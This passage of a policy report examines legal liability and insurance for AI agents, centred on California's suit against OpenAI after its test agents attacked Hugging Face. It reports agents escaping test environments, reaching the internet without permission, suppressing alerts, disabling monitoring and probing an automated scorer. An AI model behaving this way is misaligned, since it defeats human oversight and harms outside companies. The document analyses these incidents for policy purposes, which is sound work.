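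OpenAI's argument that every lab has the same problem may not help it much in court. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most of its competitors lacked them too. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The argument is stronger as one about fairness, because OpenAI's own disclosures supplied much of the evidence against the company.

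### Why profits and practices could matter more than damages

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported large losses by third parties. If a court could order only compensation, OpenAI might owe very little, even if its testing had put thousands of companies at risk. California Attorney General Bonta's office complains about this mismatch in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

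OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure indicates what a developer can save by not monitoring its agents.

**Example – A developer that saves $20 million by not monitoring**

A developer spends $100 million a year running agents in internal tests. Monitoring them would cost $20 million and would prevent any break-in. Without monitoring, there is a 50% chance each year that the agents break into another company and do $10 million of damage.

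If the developer has to pay for the damage, skipping monitoring saves it $20 million a year and costs it an average of $5 million, leaving it $15 million ahead. If a court also takes away the $20 million saved in the year of a break-in, the average cost rises to $15 million, and the developer is still $5 million ahead. Even with both penalties, monitoring would be cheaper only if the chance of a break-in were above two in three, because the developer keeps the saving in years without one.

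A court order to monitor the agents applies even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a company that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. For the question of who or what watches the agents, that makes the order the most important thing Bonta is asking for.

California's courts long limited awards under the state's Unfair Competition Law to money that a company had taken from its victims. A state law that took effect in 2024 allows the attorney general to seek the company's profits as well, but OpenAI's profits would be hard to calculate. OpenAI never sold the internal research model that drove the attack, so Bonta would have to link careless testing to money OpenAI made elsewhere, perhaps by arguing that it brought products to market sooner. It would be simpler to use the money OpenAI saved on monitoring, but OpenAI could reply that a saving is not a profit.

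The civil penalties depend on how a court counts violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person who saw a misleading statement (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The number of hostile actions comes from Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The counting method in the last row is plausible. In a California case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, the courts counted thousands of misleading materials, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty was $302 million after an appeal. OpenAI could therefore owe much more for what it told the public about its tests than for what its agents did to Hugging Face.

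### What the state has to prove

For the nuisance claim, California has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a considerable number of people, but Hugging Face is one company. Bonta argues that a future incident could reach any computer connected to the internet, though a court may want more than a possibility. Evidence about the other 80 or so incidents would help show a pattern, which may explain why the state is pressing so hard for details.

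The state also has to connect the danger to OpenAI's conduct. In a case about lead paint, California's courts held manufacturers responsible because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. If a judge applies a similar test here, the case will depend heavily on what OpenAI knew before July.

OpenAI's own account contains several warnings:

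- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed.

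OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand what the earlier messages meant. That may be true, and it would make the company disorganised rather than reckless, but a court can treat what employees knew as what the company knew.

A weak point in Bonta's complaint is its statement that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference does not help OpenAI much, because in both accounts it took more than a week to notice the problem.

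The nuisance claim could also fail if the danger has passed. Courts order companies to end a nuisance that still exists, and OpenAI can argue that it fixed its testing in August. Bonta can point to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Some judges distrust this use of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of a lawful product. That objection has less force against OpenAI, because the harm came from its tests rather than from anything it had sold. The tests look more like a traditional nuisance, such as a quarry whose blasting throws rocks onto the neighbours' land.

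The deception claim is easier to prove in one respect. The state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every test. If its earlier promises were that narrow, it may not have misled anyone. General assurances about caring for safety are also hard to prove false. The state has a stronger case if OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, promised continuous monitoring that the tests did not have, as Bonta alleges.

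Winning on deception alone might change little. A court could order OpenAI to stop making inaccurate promises, and OpenAI could comply by promising less.

### A test with no customer

OpenAI's test had no buyer who could demand safeguards in a contract or ask for proof of insurance, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses but not for the danger to anyone else, and California's courts generally refuse to award damages for purely economic loss caused by a stranger's negligence. The EU's new product liability law would not normally cover a test like this.

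Criminal law is also hard to apply to the break-in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told KQED that people would probably call the intrusion cyber-espionage if a foreign state had ordered it. But US hacking law punishes intentional access, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone outside the test.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. According to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack under this law. But a company that suffers a data breach may have to disclose it under California law, so the victim of an AI agent can have a stricter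 duty to report than the developer that lost control of the agent.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work is unfinished because AI keeps changing. Lawmakers had weakened the bill to overcome industry opposition. Even a stricter duty to report would inform only officials, because reports under this law go to the state, not the public.

Because the companies have no duty to disclose such incidents, nobody outside them knows how common the incidents are. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. The others may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them.

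The lawsuit could discourage disclosure, because developers that see the state use OpenAI's reports against it may decide to publish less. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions. Attorneys general from other states have demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A legal duty to report would promote openness better than a lawsuit, because it would also apply to companies that don't disclose voluntarily.

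OpenAI protected its paying customers better than it protected strangers on the internet. It concluded in its technical report that safeguards already used in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a reason to switch off filters that block hacking, since it wanted to measure hacking, but it could still have monitored the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". The difference in safeguards suggests that selling a product gives a developer an incentive to supervise it, and that this incentive is weaker when there is no sale.

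### Chatbot lawsuits and whether AI output is a product

Other states are suing OpenAI over a product it does sell, ChatGPT. Florida sued in June 2026, naming chief executive Sam Altman personally. The state brought claims for strict liability, negligence, deception and public nuisance, and asked for damages, profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

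By November at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT. Boone reports that they accuse the chatbot of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to harm themselves or others. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report a user's violent activity before a mass school shooting.

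Unlike the Hugging Face case, these cases involve a product on the market and people who suffered physical harm. But strict liability applies to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as a product. California's lawsuit avoids this problem.

Older cases favour developers. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable when two readers of its mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. But in May 2025, after a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a federal judge in Florida let the product claims go ahead as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

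The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose design consists largely of how it replies. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a tendency to agree with a delusional user could fall on either side. The distinction is easier to apply to agents that act, because a break-in is hard to describe as an idea or advice. If an agent on sale to the public attacked a company's servers, that company would have a better argument that a defective product caused the harm than someone who followed a chatbot's advice would. It would still have to overcome the limits on claims for purely financial loss.

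California has not brought a product liability claim over the Hugging Face break-in, so the question does not arise there. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but the model escaped from a test and never went on sale.

### Federal limits on state law

California's case also depends on Congress leaving states free to act. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decisions. The California Attorney General's Office sent several letters opposing the ban, arguing that states can respond faster to a fast-changing technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

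A federal law of this kind might not have stopped the suit against OpenAI. Nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to paint makers and quarries as well as AI developers, so a ban on AI-specific state laws could leave those laws in force while removing California's incident-reporting requirement. A broader ban on any state action that affects how companies develop AI could block the order Bonta wants.

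Losing state AI laws would matter more for internal tests than for products, because a chatbot company would still face pressure from customers who could leave, while a developer whose agents attack strangers during a test would not.

### What has changed at OpenAI

OpenAI made its main changes three months before California sued. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It introduced stronger isolation for tests that run untrusted code. It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and of all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

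The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

The lawsuit cannot have caused these changes, although the fear of one may have contributed. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI also had another reason to act, because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and its own framework committed it to pausing in that case. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini,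 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The incident was expensive even without a court case, as experts told Forlini that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The agents still work mostly on their own, with software monitoring them and a person stepping in only after an alert. This resembles the observer role at level 5 of the autonomy scale. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to stop most of the two-and-a-half-day attack. But the agents averaged nearly 300 hostile actions an hour, so they could have taken several hundred before anyone paused them. Losses can also mount quickly, as when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in less than an hour.

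The monitoring has also failed at least once since August, when agents inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and switched monitoring off. In November OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, the 20% cost of monitoring could rise, and so could the saving from cutting it back.

Bonta wants to take that decision away from OpenAI. The complaint quotes current and former employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so the state is concerned about more than the damage from one break-in. For now, OpenAI sets its new safeguards itself and can loosen them without anyone's approval. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A court order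 would prevent OpenAI from doing the same with its monitoring, but would not bind the other three companies.

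## Insurers that exclude AI losses

Few companies that use AI agents will face a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. Many are more likely to face pressure from an insurer when they renew their policies each year. Until recently, ordinary business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI losses, so an insurer that covered injuries would often have had to pay whether a person or a program caused them. The industry calls this silent coverage. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to remove part of it. A company that knows it has lost this coverage has more reason to supervise its agents.

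### How an AI loss moves through a company's policies

General liability insurance pays when a company injures someone, damages their property, or harms them in certain other ways, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a mistake in the company's services costs a client money. Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of a cyberattack or data breach, including lost business, system repairs and legal fees.

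**Example – Five mistakes by a kitchen company's agent**

A company that designs and fits kitchens gives an agent its own logins for design software, email, files and ordering.

| Mistake | Policy most likely to pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies weak brackets; a cupboard falls on a customer | General liability | An AI exclusion, if the policy has one |
| Sends a landlord a wrong cost estimate | Professional liability | Wording that leaves AI work unclear |
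| Emails login details to a fraudster, who steals customer data | Cyber | Usually none |
| Deletes the company's project files | Cyber | Nobody broke in |
| Orders 400 worktops instead of 40 | None | A bad purchase is an ordinary business cost |

None of the three policies clearly covers the deleted files. Standard general liability forms do not treat electronic data as property, and professional cover applies only when a client makes a claim. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as an intrusion or an employee exceeding their permissions, but the agent had permission. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, but the insurer could argue that every system worked and the agent made a bad choice.

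Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a real case with the same structure, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, using access that Yue had given it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla sells AI insurance, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of a login.

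A single mistake can also involve several policies. The insurer Chubb expects disputes over which policy applies and how to apply its definitions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who files a court document with invented citations. Several specialist products expressly cover invented output, but whether the lawyer's ordinary professional policy pays depends on its wording.

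*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which leaves customers to argue about cover after a loss.

### The standard exclusion and W.R. Berkley's broader one

Many US insurers build their general liability policies from forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO made three optional AI exclusions available (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

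| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The broadest form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. Most current agents would meet that definition because they work by writing text and commands.

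US courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later injury, the exclusion could still apply. The standard form would make no allowance even if the contractor had checked the estimate line by line.

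Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's form for directors', professional and fiduciary policies excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, as well as claims that a company had inadequate AI policies or training. If shareholders sued directors for letting an agent run unsupervised, a policy with this form would probably not pay. That puts pressure on the people who decide how closely to supervise agents, although companies often cover their directors' legal costs themselves.

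### Filed exclusions and adopted ones

Insurers usually have to file a new form with state regulators before using it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

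This count does not support the headline about "thousands of policies". Each record in force means that an insurer may use a form in one state, so an insurer that files the same form across the country can account for dozens of records. The count does not show how many customers have the exclusion. That number could be much larger than 2,369, since one form can go on thousands of policies, or much smaller if insurers are not using the forms they filed. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed.

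Insurers may file exclusions early just to have the option of using them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes companies filing at the start of the year to be ready for the main renewal season. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expects adoption to follow soon.

Insurers can also narrow cover without adding a clause labelled as an AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns that the change may appear in a definition, a revised base form or a question on the application.

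### How cyber insurers responded to the escaped agents

Cyber insurers have mostly taken a different approach. In August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, Reuters interviewed analysts and eight executives at major companies. The resulting report, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), named MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their policies and adapting the language for more autonomous systems.

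Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover because customers wanted AI risks included in broad policies. Both insurers were describing products they sell, and neither had yet had to settle a large claim over an escaped agent.

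Some executives said that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, a loss that some insurers may classify as outside cyber cover. The second exclusion would matter more for the use of unsupervised agents, because the deployer would bear the cost of decisions that nobody reviewed.

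### Why insurers are wary

Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few AI losses to work from. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Record-keeping explains part of the shortage. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because other AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' and liability claims (Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

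Lawsuit counts are a rough substitute for claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that suits involving the leading AI models roughly tripled from 2023, while business spending on those models grew about 25-fold. Suits per dollar of spending therefore fell to about 12% of their 2023 level. That could mean AI is becoming safer to use, but people often sue a year or more after the harm, so the count is still missing suits over recent use.

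Insurers also struggle to establish who caused a loss. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, the broker WTW expects disputes between model developers, data suppliers, the companies that install the systems and the people who use them. Li adds that an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, and that its records are often too sparse to reconstruct what it did.

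Exclusions are also harder to use when the cause of a loss is unclear, because in US courts the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that AI is often impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss, so broad exclusions will lead to disputes and gaps in cover. Marsh earns its money by finding cover for clients, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions, but the difficulty is real. A company could even benefit from keeping poor records of what its agent did, because the insurer would have less evidence to rely on.

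Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance every year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If every customer uses the same model and one fault would hit them all, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $10 billion in the other.

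Human review could reduce this danger, because 10,000 separate reviewers are unlikely to miss the same fault on the same day. Lyons gives the example of an inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products before any person notices. An insurer worried about accumulation therefore has a reason to value reviewers for more than the ordinary mistakes they catch, but ISO's exclusion applies whether or not a customer has them.

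### Companies that merely use AI rarely appear in the loss data

Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits found that deployers barely appear in them so far. As the title indicates, deepfakes and copyright disputes account for much of the recorded harm. A company that uses an agent to answer customers or pay suppliers is a different kind of defendant from a developer that trained a model on copyrighted books.

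Counts of incidents and lawsuits cannot show how often agents fail, because they do not measure how much work the agents did. They also exclude mistakes that stay private. If an agent deletes files belonging to the company that uses it, the company has nobody to sue except perhaps the developer, and it has little reason to tell a journalist. When a customer gets a refund, there is also no lawsuit to count.

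The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced a report with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a company that sells AI liability insurance. It found that gaps in ordinary policies leave deployers with most of the risk (Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026)). This is compatible with the earlier finding, because deployers may have had few recorded losses so far and still have to pay for most future losses themselves.

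The low number of court cases matters more than the gap in cover when a company decides how much to supervise its AI. A finance director who sees few similar companies in court will find it hard to justify a reviewer's salary on the grounds that the company's insurance excludes AI losses.

### When an exclusion makes review worthwhile

The earlier example of an agent whose failures each cause $50,000 of harm shows how much the deployer's knowledge and wealth matter. Review costs $40 a task and cuts the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.05%. Assume that the deployer is legally responsible for all of the harm, and that any insurance covers it in full, at a premium that is the same with or without review.

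| Deployer's position | Expected cost of dropping review | Is $40 of review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers every failure | $0 | No |
| The policy excludes AI, and the deployer can pay | $75 | Yes |
| The policy excludes AI, but the deployer does not know | $75, though it expects $0 | It thinks not |
| The policy excludes AI, and the deployer has only $10,000 | $15 | No |
| The policy covers only reviewed tasks | $100 | Yes |

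An exclusion can encourage a company to review its AI's work, even if the policy doesn't mention review, because the company bears any AI losses itself. A company whose policy covers those losses also has some reason to review, since most policies have a deductible and a company with many claims pays more at renewal.

The exclusion also makes AI less attractive in general. Even with review, this deployer bears $25 of expected harm per task, which its policy would have covered if an employee had made the same mistake. It might keep the work with employees, or accept the loss because AI does the work more cheaply.

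Making cover depend on review gives deployers the largest incentive in the table to keep reviewing, because a deployer that stops loses its cover for every failure, including those a reviewer would have missed. But as with control rules, deployers may be able to comply by approving the AI's work without reading it. Such approvals gain them nothing under a plain exclusion, so a review condition that the insurer never checks can lead to worse supervision than no cover at all.

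### Do insurers require human review?

There are early signs that insurers consider human oversight and AI governance, mostly from statements by people in the industry. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews), Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy and belongs to a US association of insurance advisers, reported starting to see insurers look for human involvement in AI-assisted messages to clients. Leledakis also saw more interest in logging and auditing AI outputs, but could not confirm that AI governance was a standard or decisive test for cover. Chubb calls governance central to insurability, and its guide for risk managers advises customers to document their AI governance before renewal. Neither statement is a policy term that denies payment when nobody reviewed the agent's work.

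Cyber insurance shows how such a condition could work. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it to protect only the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

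A company that tells its insurer that a person reviews every AI action would take a similar risk. Its logs might show 300 approvals in ten minutes, and an insurer facing a large claim would have good reason to check them. But that check would come after a loss, and the company takes this risk only if the insurer asked about human review.

Existing cyber insurance conditions are a poor substitute. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found no standard cyber control that would have helped in 329 of them. Multi-factor authentication, for example, confirms who is logging in but does not check whether an agent with a valid login has made a sensible decision. Kenneally classified the incidents personally and sells a product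 for this problem, so the exact share deserves caution.

### How companies behave without cover

The claim that missing insurance holds companies back rests mainly on predictions. One is in the title of *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes another, by the AI insurance company AIUC, in which an AI catastrophe leads insurers to withdraw cover and businesses to lose enthusiasm for AI. Both are plausible, but neither is an observed case of a company delaying an agent or putting a person back in charge because it lacked insurance.

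Companies' behavior points weakly in the opposite direction. In a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, cited in Rosanes's article on contractors, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Cost estimating was the most common use. During part of the same period, insurers were filing exclusions for the policies these contractors carry. The survey does not show how contractors would have behaved with better cover, and many may have answered before their policies came up for renewal.

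The Geneva Association, an international insurance industry body, found that firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident tended to be more interested in insuring against its risks. This is a stated preference, but it suggests that many firms adopt the technology first and consider cover later. Neil Kessler, head of the insurance broker CRC Specialty, says businesses recognise the exposure but may not buy AI cover until they see real losses (Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*), which would mean they are choosing to carry the risk.

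Other companies bear AI losses themselves without having chosen to. Kenneally says many have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Both accounts come from the insurance trade, which benefits when customers worry, and neither measures how many companies have lost cover. A company that wrongly believes it is insured will supervise its agents as if it were, so the exclusion affects its behaviour only after an insurer rejects a claim, when the harm has already happened.

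Customers could refuse to hire suppliers that are not insured against AI losses, and many already ask for a certificate of insurance. But the usual certificate lists the policies and their limits, not every exclusion, so a supplier whose policy excludes AI can often produce the same certificate as one whose policy does not.

The largest developers have the least need for an insurer. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history. It had announced $13 billion of new investment the same month. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers would not offer enough cover. Money held back for claims cannot be spent on computing power, but a developer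 that can pay its own claims can keep running its agents without an insurer asking who supervises them.

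## Insurance that prices an agent's actions

Some insurers now expressly cover AI losses that others exclude. The industry calls this affirmative coverage. It weakens a company's reason to supervise its agent unless the premium or the terms depend on how the company runs the agent.

### The case that insurance makes autonomy possible

The fullest case for affirmative coverage is *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 blueprint by Cristian Trout and 36 co-authors from insurers, universities, AI companies and other organisations. They argue that insurance has long enabled risky technology. Electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited what an accident could cost them, and financiers still won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market.

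Insurance can have this effect without making the technology any safer.

**Example – A $2 million risk**

A company worth $3 million could save $40,000 a year by letting an agent handle its payments unsupervised. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. On average the company would gain $20,000 a year, but its owner does not want to risk losing two-thirds of the business.

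An insurer offers to cover the loss for $30,000 a year. The owner accepts, keeps $10,000 of the saving and lets the agent run, though the chance of a $2 million loss has not changed.

The blueprint cites surveys suggesting that many companies are in this owner's position. In one, about 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation" of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. In another, by the Geneva Association, more than 90% of respondents wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. If a lack of insurance is holding these companies back, it is already a counterweight to the incentives for autonomy, and affirmative coverage would remove it. But companies that slow down because they fear errors may want a better agent rather than insurance, and survey respondents who say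 they want coverage don't have to buy it.

AIUC also estimates that about $200 billion of US output over ten years depends on insurers' contribution. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4%. That forecast depends partly on a score for how ready the country is for AI. AIUC assumed that the score would be 0.79 with good institutions and 0.71 without them, and scaled the forecast accordingly. The $200 billion follows from that assumption, so it is not evidence that insurance has such an effect.

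### Tests instead of loss statistics

Insurers usually enter a new market with limited cover and expand it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, and most of the claims in a three-year record would involve agents no longer in use.

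They propose a premium based largely on tests:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers would estimate it from past cases and from red teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find out how much damage it can do. They would estimate the probability of an incident by simulating the customer's ordinary work and counting the failures. They would measure usage directly, much as some car insurers record miles driven. The adjustments cover the system's design, its sector and the danger of many claims at once.

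Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that insurers can price a technology with few past losses. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Unlike a reactor, however, an AI agent may behave differently during an inspection. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. Basing premiums on test scores would also give developers a financial reason to train agents for the test.

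The blueprint also proposes that insurers reward customers that meet a recognised safety standard. AIUC-1, one of the four standards it compares, requires an agent to pass new tests every quarter. The blueprint discloses that AIUC maintains this standard. Insurers would also ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets, and how often people override it, so supervision could affect the price.

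Evidence on whether insurers reduce harm this way is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers more careful, or careful firms may have been more likely to buy insurance. The blueprint acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers can reduce harm by improving security.

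Suppose the tests did measure risk accurately. In the earlier example of a $50,000 failure, an insurer charging the expected loss plus 5% would set the premium at $26.25 a task with human review and $105 without it. Review costs $40 and saves $78.75 in premium, so the deployer keeps it. With the better agent, which fails in only 0.1% of unreviewed tasks, the premium without review falls to $52.50. Review then saves only $26.25, less than it costs, so the deployer drops it. Accurate premiums recreate the incentives of full liability, including the incentive to stop reviewing a reliable agent.

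### What insurers sell now

Munich Re and the startups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker offer standalone AI liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which takes its figures from The Information. Coverage limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues describe current products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and expect the largest deployments to need 10 to 100 times as much cover.

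The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses whose agents serve customers, make payments or run other operations. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it will be available from 1 January 2027 and will pay after an "AI Incident". An incident can occur when an agent:

- does something outside the job it was given
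- skips an approval that it needed
- reveals data that it had no permission to share
- gives inaccurate or dangerous output
- does not stay within the controls that the company has set.

The policy may cover the cost of investigating and recovering from the incident and correcting the output, as well as money lost through unapproved payments. It may also cover usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by other people, including those for injury and property damage.

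The kitchen company whose agent deleted its project files could have a better claim under this policy than under its ordinary ones, because a claim does not depend on a break-in. Its order for 400 worktops instead of 40 is a harder case. If the company required approval for orders above 100 and the agent ordered without it, the loss fits the definition. If the company let the agent order without limits, it would have to argue that the order was an inaccurate output. The wording therefore gives companies some reason to set limits for their agents. But an unsupervised agent can still cause an "AI Incident", so a company can benefit from the policy without supervising its agent.

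Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). In the United States, non-admitted insurers can generally set their wording and prices without state approval, which suits a new risk. But the customer takes on more risk, because state guarantee funds usually don't pay claims if a non-admitted insurer fails.

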